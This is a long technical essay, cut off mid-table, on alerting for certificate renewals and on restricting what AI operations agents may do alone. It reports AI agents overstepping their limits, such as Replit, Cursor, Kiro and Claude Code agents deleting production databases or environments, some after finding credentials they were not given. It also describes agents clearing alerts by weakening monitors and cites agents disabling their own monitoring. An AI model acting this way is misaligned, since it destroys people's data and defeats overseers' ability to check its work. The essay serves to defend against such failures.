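Even a working alert can fail if the person who receives it draws the wrong conclusion. Certainly's test sites went down on Saturday 24 May 2025, and monitoring paged the engineer on duty within an hour. Several other alerts had arrived with it, and their causes had been brief (djeffery, 2025, *Certainly*). The engineer assumed that this one would clear up as well, acknowledged it, and planned to look again on Tuesday, after the holiday weekend. Most of Certainly's alerts repeat while a problem lasts, but this one didn't. A colleague took over on Monday, looked again and found the cause in seven minutes. The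 sites had been down for 49 hours. Certainly also blamed inexperience, because the service needed so little attention that newer staff hardly knew it.

### Four layers of alerts

Since any one alert can fail, an operator needs several that fail for different reasons. The table sets out four layers.

| Layer | Alert when | Would have caught | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal job | A certificate is due and there is still no new one after two attempts | ImprovMX's bad credential; Certainly's changed tool | A new certificate that never reaches the servers |
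| Days left | The certificate that clients receive is too close to its end date | Azure's uninstalled certificates in 2013 | Servers that are not on the monitor's list |
| Outcome check | An ordinary client outside the system can't connect and complete a task | Certainly's expired test sites, within minutes | Problems that haven't started yet |
| Monitor alarm | A regular signal from the monitoring system stops | A crashed monitor or a broken route for alerts | A monitor that runs with the wrong settings |

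An alert on the **renewal job** gives the earliest warning, which for ImprovMX would have been weeks before the outage. Prometheus' *Alerting*, from the documentation of a widely used open-source monitoring system, recommends paging someone when a scheduled job has gone too long without success and this will cause problems for users. The usual limit is the time for two full runs. A job that runs every four hours and takes one hour gets a limit of ten hours, so a single failure doesn't page anyone. For certificates, the alert has to depend instead on whether a certificate that was due for renewal now has a replacement, because a daily renewal program finishes successfully even on the many days when it has nothing to renew.

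A job can also succeed on every run and still let a certificate expire. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* announces that the lifetime of its standard certificates will fall from 90 days to 64 in February 2027 and to 45 in February 2028. Some operators renew on a fixed 60-day schedule, which leaves 30 days to spare today and will leave four after the 2027 change. After the 2028 change, each certificate will expire 15 days before the next run without triggering any alert for a failed job.

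The monitor should calculate the days left from the end date of the certificate that the server presents. CyberFOX's *SSL Certificate Automation Failure* (2025) describes an outage in which an automated import failed and the expired certificate stayed in service overnight. Staff noticed at 7:30 the next morning and installed the new certificate by hand in 15 minutes. After a similar incident in September 2025, Zendesk (2025) committed to making its current system automatically copy the latest certificates from an older system, and to setting up alerts for certificates close to expiry.

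A server usually sends at least one intermediate certificate along with its own, to link it to the root certificate, and intermediate certificates expire too. Flamme (2020), writing on a mailing list, quotes an administrator who monitored all of a company's important websites. When an intermediate certificate expired in May 2020, the monitor missed it because it read only the server certificates, which were still valid. The administrator described "massive damage" to the company. A monitor should therefore alert on the earliest expiry date among the certificates a client relies on.

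Until June 2025, many operators had a free backup alert because Let's Encrypt emailed subscribers whose certificates were about to expire. *Expiration Notification Service Has Ended* (Aas, 2025) explains that Let's Encrypt stopped because more subscribers had reliable automation, and because the emails cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, added complexity, and required it to keep millions of email addresses. The emails relied on records of which certificates Let's Encrypt had issued, so they could reveal a missing renewal but not a new certificate that nobody had installed. Aas suggests that operators use a monitoring company instead, as ImprovMX did.

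An alert based on days left also can't catch a certificate that the authority revokes early. Silverman (2026), an engineer at Shopify, describes a newer method called ACME Renewal Information. Shopify used to renew its merchants' certificates when 30 days remained, and its system had no way to learn of a revocation. Now it regularly asks Let's Encrypt for a suggested renewal window and picks a random time inside it. If Let's Encrypt has to revoke a certificate, it can move the window earlier, and Shopify's next check will pick up the change. An operator could use the same information for an alert that fires when the window has closed and the server still presents the old certificate. The operator should keep a days-left alert too, because the authority's renewal service can also fail.

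The **outcome check** should fail whenever a real user's connection would fail. It opens a new connection from outside the system, using the same root certificates as an ordinary client and ignoring no errors, and then completes a small real task, such as downloading a package for Bazel or sending a message for ImprovMX. It has to cover IPv4 and IPv6 separately, as well as each load balancer that might have its own copy of the certificate. For an internal certificate like the one at Epic Games, the check runs from another machine on the company's network and connects the way the other services do.

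If a delivery network sits in front of the servers, the operator needs one check through that network and another directly to its own servers. The first tests what users receive, and the second can catch an expiring certificate that users never see but the delivery network relies on.

The usual way to detect a failure of the monitoring system is an alert that always fires, such as the one described in Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog*. The monitoring system sends this alert continuously to a separate service, along the same route as real alerts. If it stops arriving because the monitor has crashed, a password has changed or a firewall blocks the way, the separate service notifies someone. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts* presents this as a last resort for faults that also disable the rest of the monitoring, such as the loss of a company's whole internet connection. The separate service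 therefore has to run outside the network it helps monitor.

This kind of signal would not have helped Certainly, whose monitors were running and could send alerts. To catch a wrong setting, someone has to test the monitor on a bad certificate and check that it sends an alert. The company already had sites with expired certificates for browser makers to test against, and it could have used them to test its own monitoring. After the incident, it corrected the setting and confirmed that the alert fires on an expired certificate.

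One such test isn't enough, because each monitor had its own setting, and one could be correct while another was wrong. Google's *Monitoring* recommends keeping monitoring settings in files that engineers review like program code. All the monitors for ordinary sites could then share one template, and a test of the template would cover them all. Certainly's plan was to move to this arrangement by the end of July 2026. Google also recommends testing that each alert reaches the right engineers, since an alert may not fire until months or years after someone sets it up.

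### Who hears about it, and when

A warning that a certificate expires in two weeks shouldn't wake anyone. Google divides alerts into tickets, emails and pages, and keeps pages for urgent problems that a person can do something about. Its engineers can respond with real urgency only a few times a day, and they start to skim or ignore pages that come too often. Sending the warning by email is risky too. The team that runs Bigtable, one of Google's databases, once turned off its email alerts because there were too many to look into.

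Sending alerts early doesn't guarantee an early response either. One of Hochstein's readers described emails from a certificate issuer that begin 30 days before expiry. The recipients typically wait until a week is left, so they mostly learn from the early emails that they can ignore emails. It seems better to send no alerts while the automation still has time to succeed, and then to give each alert to someone who has to act on it.

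The thresholds below are examples for a 47-day certificate that a program renews two thirds of the way through its lifetime, when about 16 days remain.

| Days left on the certificate users receive | Situation | Who is notified |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | Renewal is due | Nobody; the program tries every day |
| 14 | Two days of attempts have failed | The owner group, by a ticket with one named person on it |
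| 10 | Users still receive the old certificate | The person on duty, by direct message in working hours |
| 5 | Still no change | The person on duty and the group's manager, by page |
| Any number | The outcome check fails | The person on duty, by page at any hour, then a backup after 15 minutes without a reply |
| Any number | The monitor's regular signal stops | The person on duty for monitoring, by page from the separate service |

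An operator whose certificates have different lifetimes should set these thresholds as a fraction of each certificate's lifetime. Let's Encrypt also offers six-day certificates, and a ten-day warning would fire constantly for those.

Certainly's 49-hour outage suggests two further rules. An alert should repeat until the problem is gone, even after someone acknowledges the alert. Only a successful check of what users receive should close it, because the engineer who acknowledged Certainly's alert believed the problem would go away.

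### What more frequent renewals do to the odds

A simple model shows how much the alerts matter. Suppose an organisation has $N$ certificates and renews each one $r$ times a year. A share $f$ of renewals fail and stay failed until a person steps in, and alerts miss a share $m$ of those failures. If staff repair every failure they hear about in time, then:

$$\text{expected outages per year} = N \times r \times f \times m$$

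Suppose there are 1,000 certificates, 0.5 per cent of renewals fail, and alerts miss 2 per cent of those failures. Both rates are invented. The earlier estimate of 7,800 renewals a year assumed that each certificate is renewed on its last day, but a program that renews after two thirds of a 47-day lifetime renews each certificate about every 31 days.

| | Yearly renewal | Renewal at two thirds of 47 days |
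|---|---|---|
| Renewals per year | 1,000 | 11,650 |
| Failures per year | 5 | 58 |
| Failures that alerts miss, which become outages | 0.1 | 1.2 |

With the same automation and alerts, outages rise from one in ten years to slightly more than one a year. Returning to one in ten years would require alerts that miss only about one failure in 580, instead of one in 50. Staff would also handle about 57 alerts a year, up from five, with about two weeks to respond to each.

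A second layer of alerts could do much of this. If it also misses 2 per cent of failures, but for reasons unrelated to the first layer's misses, both layers miss only one failure in 2,500, and expected outages fall to about 0.02 a year. If both layers read the same list of domains, however, and gaps in that list cause half of each layer's misses, expected outages fall only to about 0.6 a year.

The model probably overstates the increase because it treats every renewal as an independent chance to fail. At Bazel, OpenTelemetry, ImprovMX and Certainly, renewals failed because somebody had changed something else, such as a DNS record, a credential or a tool. How often people make such changes doesn't depend on how often certificates renew. Renewing more frequently therefore doesn't produce 12 times as many of them, though it does reveal them sooner and leave less time to repair them.

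The model also treats failures as independent, though the same cases suggest that they often aren't. Suppose 100 certificates depend on one credential, and it breaks. If each certificate's alert works or fails separately, about 98 of the 100 alerts will fire, and whoever investigates will soon find the other two certificates. A shared failure is then easier to catch than scattered ones. But if all 100 alerts depend on one monitoring service, there is a 2 per cent chance that none fires and all 100 certificates expire. The average number of expired certificates per year stays the same, but they now expire in rare events that each take down 100 services. If all 1,000 certificates were in groups like this, the model would predict one such event about every 86 years.

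If the 100 certificates renew on different days, they expire over about a month, and staff can learn from the first outage that the other 99 are at risk. Certificates issued on the same afternoon expire together, as Azure's three did within minutes of each other. Shopify used to add a random delay of up to 72 hours to each renewal to spread the load, but Silverman notes that large bursts could still occur.

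### Alerts for an agent that renews certificates

When an agent handles renewals, its report that a certificate is in place is no better evidence than the success line in a renewal log. The agent may have checked the file on disk, connected from inside the network, or used a tool that ignores certificate errors. The check on what users receive should therefore be a separate program running under a separate account, and the agent should be able to read the results but not change the program.

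The last restriction is needed because an agent can clear an expiry alert in two ways. It can replace the certificate, or it can change the monitor by raising a threshold, removing a domain from the list or turning on the setting that Certainly had on by mistake. Either would satisfy an instruction to resolve the alert, and changing the monitor is often quicker. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

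If the agent couldn't edit the monitor at all, new certificates it sets up could go unmonitored. The agent could add domains freely, since an unnecessary check does little harm, but a person would approve each removal after checking whether the domain is gone and whether any certificate still lists it. Only people should be able to silence an alert or change who receives it.

The agent must also raise an alert when it gives up. It may run out of attempts, reach the certificate authority's request limit, or lack a permission, as in Takayama's test, where AWS's agent worked out a repair but couldn't carry it out. A program that fails usually leaves an error code, but an agent may instead leave an unread paragraph about what it tried. The operator can require the agent to record one of a few fixed results at the end of each task, such as "new certificate confirmed from outside", "still waiting"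 or "cannot continue". A result of "cannot continue" should immediately open a ticket that lists the cause, the attempts and the days left before expiry. If the agent records nothing, the alerts on days left still reach a person on schedule.

An agent may stop reporting because its account expires, its model provider has an outage, or someone turns off its daily task and forgets about it. A regular signal lets people detect this, as it does for monitors, provided that the signal depends on the agent's work. A message that only confirms the agent is running would keep arriving even if the agent had lost access to the inventory and was checking an empty list. A better signal includes the number of certificates the agent examined and the earliest expiry date it found. The monitoring system can compare both with its own figures and alert someone if they differ or if two daily reports in a row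 fail to arrive.

All of these alerts should go to people. If the agent also receives them, it can start on a repair sooner, but it shouldn't be able to acknowledge an alert on a person's behalf. One engineer acknowledged the page about Certainly's sites three minutes after it arrived, and the sites stayed down for two days. An agent could acknowledge a page in seconds.

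## Deciding which actions an agent may take alone

A renewal script usually fails by not acting, as at Bazel and ImprovMX. An operations agent can fail this way too, but it can also do something nobody asked for, such as deleting a database while trying to fix a login problem. Alerts work against missed renewals because days or weeks usually pass before they cause an outage. Alerts help little against an unwanted deletion, which may take only seconds, so the operator has to make sure beforehand that the agent can't do it.

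Because an agent chooses its own steps, the operator has to consider everything its tools and credentials allow, whatever the task. Ordinary automation can also take down a service through a small bug if one of its steps is a deletion, as Microsoft found in March 2021.

### Labels and instructions that didn't prevent a deletion

Azure Active Directory (Azure AD) handled sign-ins for Teams, Office, Xbox Live and many applications from other companies. When a user signed in, it issued a digitally signed token, and the application checked the signature against Azure AD's published list of public keys. An automated system removed old keys from the list on a schedule. Staff had marked one key "retain" because a complicated migration between clouds needed it for longer than usual. According to the preliminary analysis that Microsoft's Turscak passed on to customers in *Notification* (2021), a bug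 made the system ignore the mark.

The system removed the key at about 19:00 UTC on 15 March. Applications fetched the new list, stopped accepting tokens signed with that key, and locked out their users. Engineers restored the list at 21:05, but applications refreshed their copies at different speeds, and some storage services didn't recover until 09:25 the next morning. A backup system could issue tokens, but this didn't help while applications were checking them against the faulty list.

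After an earlier outage in September 2020, Microsoft had begun adding protections to the process for changing Azure AD. The finished phase covered adding a key, and the next phase, due by the middle of 2021, would cover removing one. Removal probably deserved protection first, because removing a key that applications still need cuts users off as soon as they refresh, while adding a key that nothing uses yet rarely causes harm.

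The "retain" mark was at least a setting that the program was supposed to read, whereas an instruction to an agent is often just text in its prompt. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent that a code freeze was in effect, meaning that nothing was supposed to change, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation and did not change the agent's access to the database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that live data was no longer protected only by an instruction.

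On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that sells software to car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent a single request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups in the same volume.

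The next day, a Saturday, people arrived at rental desks to collect their cars, but the firms no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported that Railway recovered the data after two days.

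When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed rules it had broken, including one against running destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. (Git tracks versions of program code.) Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whatever the cause was. But Crane confirms that the listed rules are consistent with Cursor's documented prompt and PocketOS's own project rules.

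Read literally, the git rule didn't even cover the deletion, which was a request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway commands. Anyone who relies on a prompt has to foresee each harmful action, and the model still has to comply. Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane blames Railway more than Cursor, saying that every Railway token could do anything. Railway's Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that Railway also had tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest type. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

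They are partly talking about different limits. As far as Abdelwahab describes them, the narrower tokens restrict where the holder can act but not what it can do there. A token for managing a production site's domains would presumably still have let its holder delete a production volume. Only a login method for outside applications allows detailed permissions. Railway has since changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion within 48 hours.

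Experiments also show that models don't reliably obey written limits. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models explicit lists of the tools they were authorised to use, but they still made unauthorised calls. Adding a filter that hid the forbidden tools and checked each call cut unauthorised calls to zero. Newer models may follow the lists better, but the filter works the same way with any model. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in a prompt "Pretty Please" requests. They are a good way to guide an agent towards sensible plans, but the operator should enforce them with a hard mechanism where one exists.

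### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

In December 2025 an AWS service was down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to it. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the outage, reported in February 2026 that Kiro had determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions. Changes like this normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't require it.

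Amazon replied that a misconfigured role caused the outage, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or a manual change. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to analyse their AWS bills, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon later made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

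The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

Both sides agree that the engineer had too much access, and Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand. But an engineer with a small fault to fix would probably have hesitated to delete everything and start again. Abdelwahab makes a similar point about Railway's customers. A person who types a command knows why, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift. Permissions that did little harm for years because nobody thought to use them become more dangerous when an agent inherits them. An operator has to consider access control and AI autonomy together, but Amazon separated them when it called the outage a "user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

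The question of blame came up again in March 2026, when Amazon met to discuss a series of outages on its shopping site and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, and that someone removed the reference before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let one user error spread too far.

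Nolan's main case involves Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was updating a website with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the live site look like duplicates that were safe to delete. The tool destroyed the network, the services and a database with years of course data, which Grigorev later recovered with help from AWS. Claude Code has settings that make it ask first, but Grigorev had let it carry out the changes from start to finish. He later wrote that this had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

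### Official guidance on agents' access

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated both recommendations in a notice to individuals that August.

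The agencies want organisations to classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and whether it is reversible. The people who design or run the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. The agencies' examples of actions that need this approval are system resets, sending data out of the network, and deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it.

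In one of their scenarios, which is close to certificate work, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. An insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. In another, an agent whose goal is maximum uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

The agencies also suggest considering alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may carry less risk. Certificate renewal is very repetitive, and ACME programs already do it. An agent is more useful for detecting failed renewals and working out why they failed.

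### Which certificate tasks an agent may do

The guidance is general, so an operator has to apply its criteria to certificates. The table below does this for a service with several servers.

| Task | What a mistake can do | How to reverse it | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read expiry dates | Nothing in production | No need | Acts alone |
| Renew | Use up the authority's request limit | Discard the new certificate; wait for the limit to reset | Acts alone by starting the renewal program, with a cap on attempts |
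| Install and reload | Cut off everyone who uses that server | Put the old certificate back, if it is still valid | Acts alone on one server; proposes the rest |
| Edit DNS to prove domain control | Make a renewal fail | Write the record again | Acts alone, on that record only |
| Edit any other DNS record | Take down a whole domain, including its email | Restore the record and wait for old copies to expire | Proposes |
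| Delete a key | Break every server or client that relies on it | Often impossible | Barred |
| Revoke a certificate | Make clients that check for revocation refuse it everywhere | Impossible | Proposes, and two people approve |

Reading an expiry date is safe because servers send it to anyone who connects. The agent doesn't need to read the private key, and it shouldn't be able to. Someone with a copy of the key can impersonate the server and, under the ACME standard, have the certificate revoked.

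Renewal adds a new certificate and leaves the old one in service, so even a badly wrong request doesn't disconnect anyone. The cap on attempts keeps the agent from using up the certificate authority's request limit.

Installing a new certificate can cause an outage. The new file may lack an intermediate certificate or come with the wrong private key. A reload may also apply other edits in the server's settings file that the agent may not know about. If the service has ten servers and users can reach any of them, a mistake on one is a small problem. Bazel had a single load balancer in front of everything, so the change could not be tried on a small part of the service first, and an agent should only have proposed it. Timing also matters, because putting the old certificate back works only if it has not expired.

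Damage from a DNS edit can stay hidden for weeks, even though the edit looks easy to reverse. OpenTelemetry's new CAA record blocked a renewal two months later, and removing the docs-staging record took down Bazel's downloads after 57 days. By then, it would be hard to connect the outage to an agent's log of a successful edit. Anyone who can edit all of a domain's records can also get certificates for it. The operator can avoid giving the renewal program that power by pointing the record that proves control of the domain to a separate zone (a set of DNS records with its own permissions) and letting the program write only there.

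The agent may propose revoking a certificate but may neither delete a key nor propose deleting one, even though revocation is the less reversible of these last two tasks in the table. Revocation can be urgent. If a key leaks, the authority may have to revoke the certificate within 24 hours, and an agent can save time by listing every server that still presents the certificate and preparing replacements. Deleting an old key is never urgent in this way, because a stolen copy still works after the owner deletes the original. People can delete old keys a few times a year, after checking that nothing uses them, and a request from an agent would only give them another chance to approve a mistake.

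Read strictly, the agencies' advice is more cautious than this table, because installing a certificate on a server that customers use is arguably not a low-risk task. An operator who takes that view can have the agent propose every installation and wait for a person to approve it. The delay rarely matters, because there is usually enough time before the certificate expires.

### When waiting costs more than a mistake

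That last point can be put as a rough rule. Approval is worth requiring when:

$$q \times p \times H > C$$

Here $p$ is the chance the agent's change is wrong, $H$ is the harm a wrong change would do, $q$ is the share of wrong changes the reviewer catches, and $C$ is the burden of the review, including the delay.

Suppose an agent wants to install a certificate on a shared load balancer 14 days before the old one expires. As invented figures, say that one change in 200 is wrong, a wrong change would cost $100,000, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of wrong changes. A review then saves $400 on average, and waiting until morning for it does almost no harm. Once the old certificate has expired, users are already locked out, so a wrong installation would add perhaps $2,000 of harm. A review now saves only $8 on average, and every minute spent waiting for it prolongs the outage.

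An operator could therefore let the agent install a certificate without approval once the old one has expired, even where it normally has to ask. The outside check on what users receive, rather than the agent, should establish that the certificate has expired, because an agent that could declare an emergency could give itself permission. The extra authority should also cover only the installation. Some of Microsoft's customers got through the 2013 outage by turning encryption off, and an agent told to restore service might do the same.

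The harm from deleting a key or revoking a certificate doesn't shrink during an outage, so for those tasks nothing changes.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

A table of permissions has no effect until the agent's credentials match it. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, the minimum access its task needs, and credentials that are issued when a privileged action requires them and expire when the job is done. AWS's agent already works this way for approved changes. By contrast, in December 2025 Kiro had the permissions of the engineer using it.

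A short lifetime would have made PocketOS's token useless by the time the agent found it. But an agent could still misuse a credential it had just received, since a ten-minute lifetime is long enough for a deletion that takes nine seconds. The credential also has to limit which operations the agent can perform and where it can perform them.

This is hard because many credentials carry powers that their names don't suggest. PocketOS's domain token could delete storage. Under the ACME standard, the account key that a renewal program uses to obtain certificates can also revoke them, so an agent that holds the key can revoke certificates even if the operator's table forbids it. It is better for the renewal program to keep the key and for the agent to have one command, which starts a renewal for a domain on the inventory. Similarly, where a cloud provider's roles are too broad, a small program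 can hold the role and offer the agent a single operation.

The agent must also not be able to find other credentials. The PocketOS deletion began when the agent read a file, which even a read-only agent may do, and the file contained a token with write authority. An agent therefore isn't read-only if it can read anything that would let it write. It should run on its own machine or account, away from engineers' files, and its searches should exclude places where people keep passwords and tokens.

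Railway now recommends that agents connect through a server that issues short-lived tokens and stores none on the user's disk. The server offers only predefined tools, and Abdelwahab writes that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. But if one of those tools deletes volumes, an agent can still delete the wrong volume.

Permissions also change, and an approval can remain in effect after the reason for it is gone. The guidance warns about systems that check permissions only at startup and then rely on the stored answer. It recommends that a central service check every request when the agent makes it. For certificates, an operator could then withdraw the agent's write access during a migration without finding and restarting every session.

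### Separate components for reading and writing

An operator can go further and split the agent, so that the part that reads logs and forms theories has no means of changing anything. The agencies suggest separate roles for planning, reading and acting. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built and tested a system along these lines, with four parts:

- The Observer plans the investigation and decides what to do next, but it can't run any command itself.
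- The Probe runs commands that only read, such as listing the programs on a server or fetching their logs.
- The Executor makes changes. It can run only commands on a fixed list, and it can have the Probe take one more look just before it acts.
- The Compressor shortens the output of the Probe and the Executor, and the Observer sees only this shortened version.

The Observer decides when there is enough evidence to call the Executor, so that part of the safeguard still depends on a model. But the Executor will refuse any command that isn't on the fixed list, however convincing the Observer's reasoning is.

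Yang and colleagues tested AOI on AIOpsLab, a benchmark with 86 tasks on running test services. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, AOI solved 58.1 per cent of them. With the same model, STRATUS, an earlier system that ties reasoning and execution more closely, solved 43.0 per cent, and the benchmark's basic agent solved 14.7 per cent. In the 13 tasks requiring a repair, AOI succeeded in seven and STRATUS in three. Yang and colleagues attribute much of AOI's advantage to the separation, because STRATUS sometimes tried a repair before finishing the diagnosis and made the fault worse.

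The comparison can't quite support that, because AOI also has a different memory and the Compressor, and a gap of four tasks is small. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, completed ten of the 13 repairs with the basic agent and no separation. A better model seems to matter more than separation for finding the right repair. Separation affects what happens when a repair is wrong, which a benchmark that counts solved tasks hardly measures.

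An agent can still be useful without write access. Amazon's Kiro team now uses an agent to investigate production alarms through read-only AWS accounts. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) reports that 96.9 per cent of the agent's tool calls only read data. When an alarm fired at 2:33 a.m. one Sunday because responses from an AI model were stalling, the agent posted a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step in less than 14 minutes. The engineer on duty read it and decided what to do.

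For certificates, the reading part would compare the inventory, the files on disk and the certificates users receive. The writing part can be an ordinary program with no model in it. Given the name of a certificate and a server, it would check that the private key matches and the domains are right, keep a copy of the old file, install the new one and reload the server. If the agent's diagnosis is wrong, the worst it can do through this program is install a valid certificate that wasn't needed.

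### Policy checks outside the model

Some limits depend on the details of a request, and a credential alone can't express them. A separate program can examine each action before it runs. *Agentao* (2026), which describes such a program, writes the decision as a function. With words in place of its symbols:

$$D:\ \text{tool} \times \text{arguments} \times \text{state} \times \text{policy} \to \{\text{allow},\ \text{prompt},\ \text{deny}\}$$

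The three results mean that the agent can act alone, must ask a person, or cannot act. The policy combines several sets of rules and puts the strictest safety checks first, so a broad "allow" elsewhere can't override them.

The same tool can be harmless or ruinous depending on the arguments an agent gives it. When an agent attaches a certificate on Google Cloud, a check could reject any replacement list that omits the certificate users currently receive, unless the new certificate is already active. That would have removed the main danger in letting an agent repair Bazel's certificate. The emergency rule depends on the system's state, since it allows an installation only if the outside check has found an expired certificate.

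A check is useful only if the agent can't go around it. PocketOS's agent sent a request straight to Railway's API from the command line instead of using one of Railway's tools for agents, so the request would have bypassed a filter on those tools. *ActPlane* (2026) addresses this by enforcing rules in the operating system, which monitors every program the agent starts, including those started by its scripts. One of its example rules stops the agent from committing code until the tests have passed. A similar rule could block a reload until the program that checks the new certificate has succeeded.

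ActPlane lets agents write rules for themselves but not weaken rules set by a higher authority. That is acceptable for additional limits, but people have to set the basic ones. An operating system rule also protects only the machine where it runs. The cloud provider checks permissions last, just before the change, whichever route the request took.

AWS released a preview of AWS Greenlight on 1 December 2026. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses automated reasoning, a form of mathematical proof by computer, to verify that the agents can't break them. A proof can cover all situations, including those that nobody thinks to test. AWS presents the service as a way to avoid making agents wait constantly for human approval.

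This could catch real faults. An attempt to prove that Azure AD's program never removes a key marked "retain" might well have exposed the bug. But a proof covers only the rules someone wrote, and it relies on the facts those rules refer to being correct. Nobody at PocketOS had written a rule about what the domain token could delete, because nobody knew it could delete anything. And if a rule allows the agent to remove unused certificates, but the inventory wrongly lists one as unused, the agent can follow the rule and still cause an outage.

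### A second approver

Someone else has to approve actions that remain too risky for the agent to take alone. After the Kiro outage, Amazon added a review by a second person. The engineer who asked the agent for the change already believes it is needed, so a colleague who wasn't involved is more likely to ask why fixing a small fault requires deleting an environment.

The approval also has to be something the agent can't supply. Crane wants destructive operations to require either confirmation through a separate channel, such as a text message or email, or typing the name of the volume. Typing the name is weaker, since an agent that can send a delete request can usually type a name too. A message to a person's phone is better, as long as the agent can't read that person's messages.

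The approver should see the exact command and its target, what would fail if the command is wrong, and how to reverse it. For a revocation, that means the certificate's serial number and a list of servers that still present the certificate, taken from the outside check rather than the agent's summary. The approval should apply only to that command. If the agent changes the command, even to correct an error, it has to ask for approval again.

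Another model can review less serious actions. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. In November 2026, Kiro added a feature in which a model approves routine actions, blocks unsafe ones and passes doubtful ones to the user. This is a reasonable way to reduce the number of prompts, because people stop reading them when there are too many. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, found that users had approved 97.1 per cent of prompts. But a reviewing model given the same misleading evidence as the agent may make the same mistake, and it can't take account of a migration that someone mentioned only in a meeting.

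People can't always be reached, either. Bazel's repair stalled because only colleagues on holiday could grant a permission it needed. If revoking a certificate takes two people and the certificate authority sets a 24-hour limit, the operator needs at least two approvers on duty at all times. They shouldn't depend on the same office or public holidays, or on the same way of signing in, since the expired certificate may belong to the company's own login page.

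## Releasing changes in stages

An agent can stay within its permissions and still make a bad change. For example, it might install a certificate file that lacks an intermediate certificate, causing some clients to refuse to connect. The damage depends on how many servers receive the file before anyone notices. In a staged release, the operator applies a change to a small share of systems first and extends it to more only if those stay healthy.

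### How a staged release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from a handbook on running large services, calls the first group the canary, after the birds that miners carried to detect poisonous gas. The other servers keep the old version and act as a control group. Amazon Web Services (2021) gave typical figures in comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which reprint a 2020 article by one of its engineers, Clare Liguori. Amazon releases configuration this way as well as program code. The procedure has five steps:

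1. Choose the first group. It should be small but receive ordinary traffic. Amazon starts with one machine, which typically handles at most 10 per cent of the requests in its location. The first region to get a change is a quiet one, to limit the harm. The second is a busy one, where customers are likely to use every feature.
2. Set the health measures. The team decides before the release which readings count as failure. Google suggests a dozen at most, chosen for how well they reveal problems that users would notice. Failed requests and slow responses work well. Processor load works badly because it can rise without harming anybody, and engineers come to ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms.
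3. Wait. A typical Amazon release waits at least an hour after the first machine, 12 hours after the first region, and two to four hours after each later group of regions. It also waits for a minimum number of requests, since a quiet hour proves little. A change reaches every region in four or five working days.
4. Compare the first group with the control group over the same period.
5. Widen or stop. If the first group does worse, the release software puts the old version back and the change goes no further.

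The comparison between the new version and the old one is easy to get wrong. If 5 per cent of traffic goes to the new version and a fifth of those requests fail, the overall error rate is 1 per cent, which may look normal, so the monitoring has to report each group separately. Comparing the servers with their own past is also risky, because a Monday release would compare a working day with a weekend. If the test lasts 30 minutes but the metric covers the past hour, errors from before the release can make a good change look bad.

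Releasing a change to a small group of servers first reduces the downtime a bad setting can cause. Suppose a setting stops each server that receives it from working, and the operator removes it after 10 minutes. Each of those servers adds 10 server-minutes of downtime, where one server-minute is one server down for one minute.

| Release | Servers affected | Minutes | Harm in server-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
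| To all 10,000 servers at once | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
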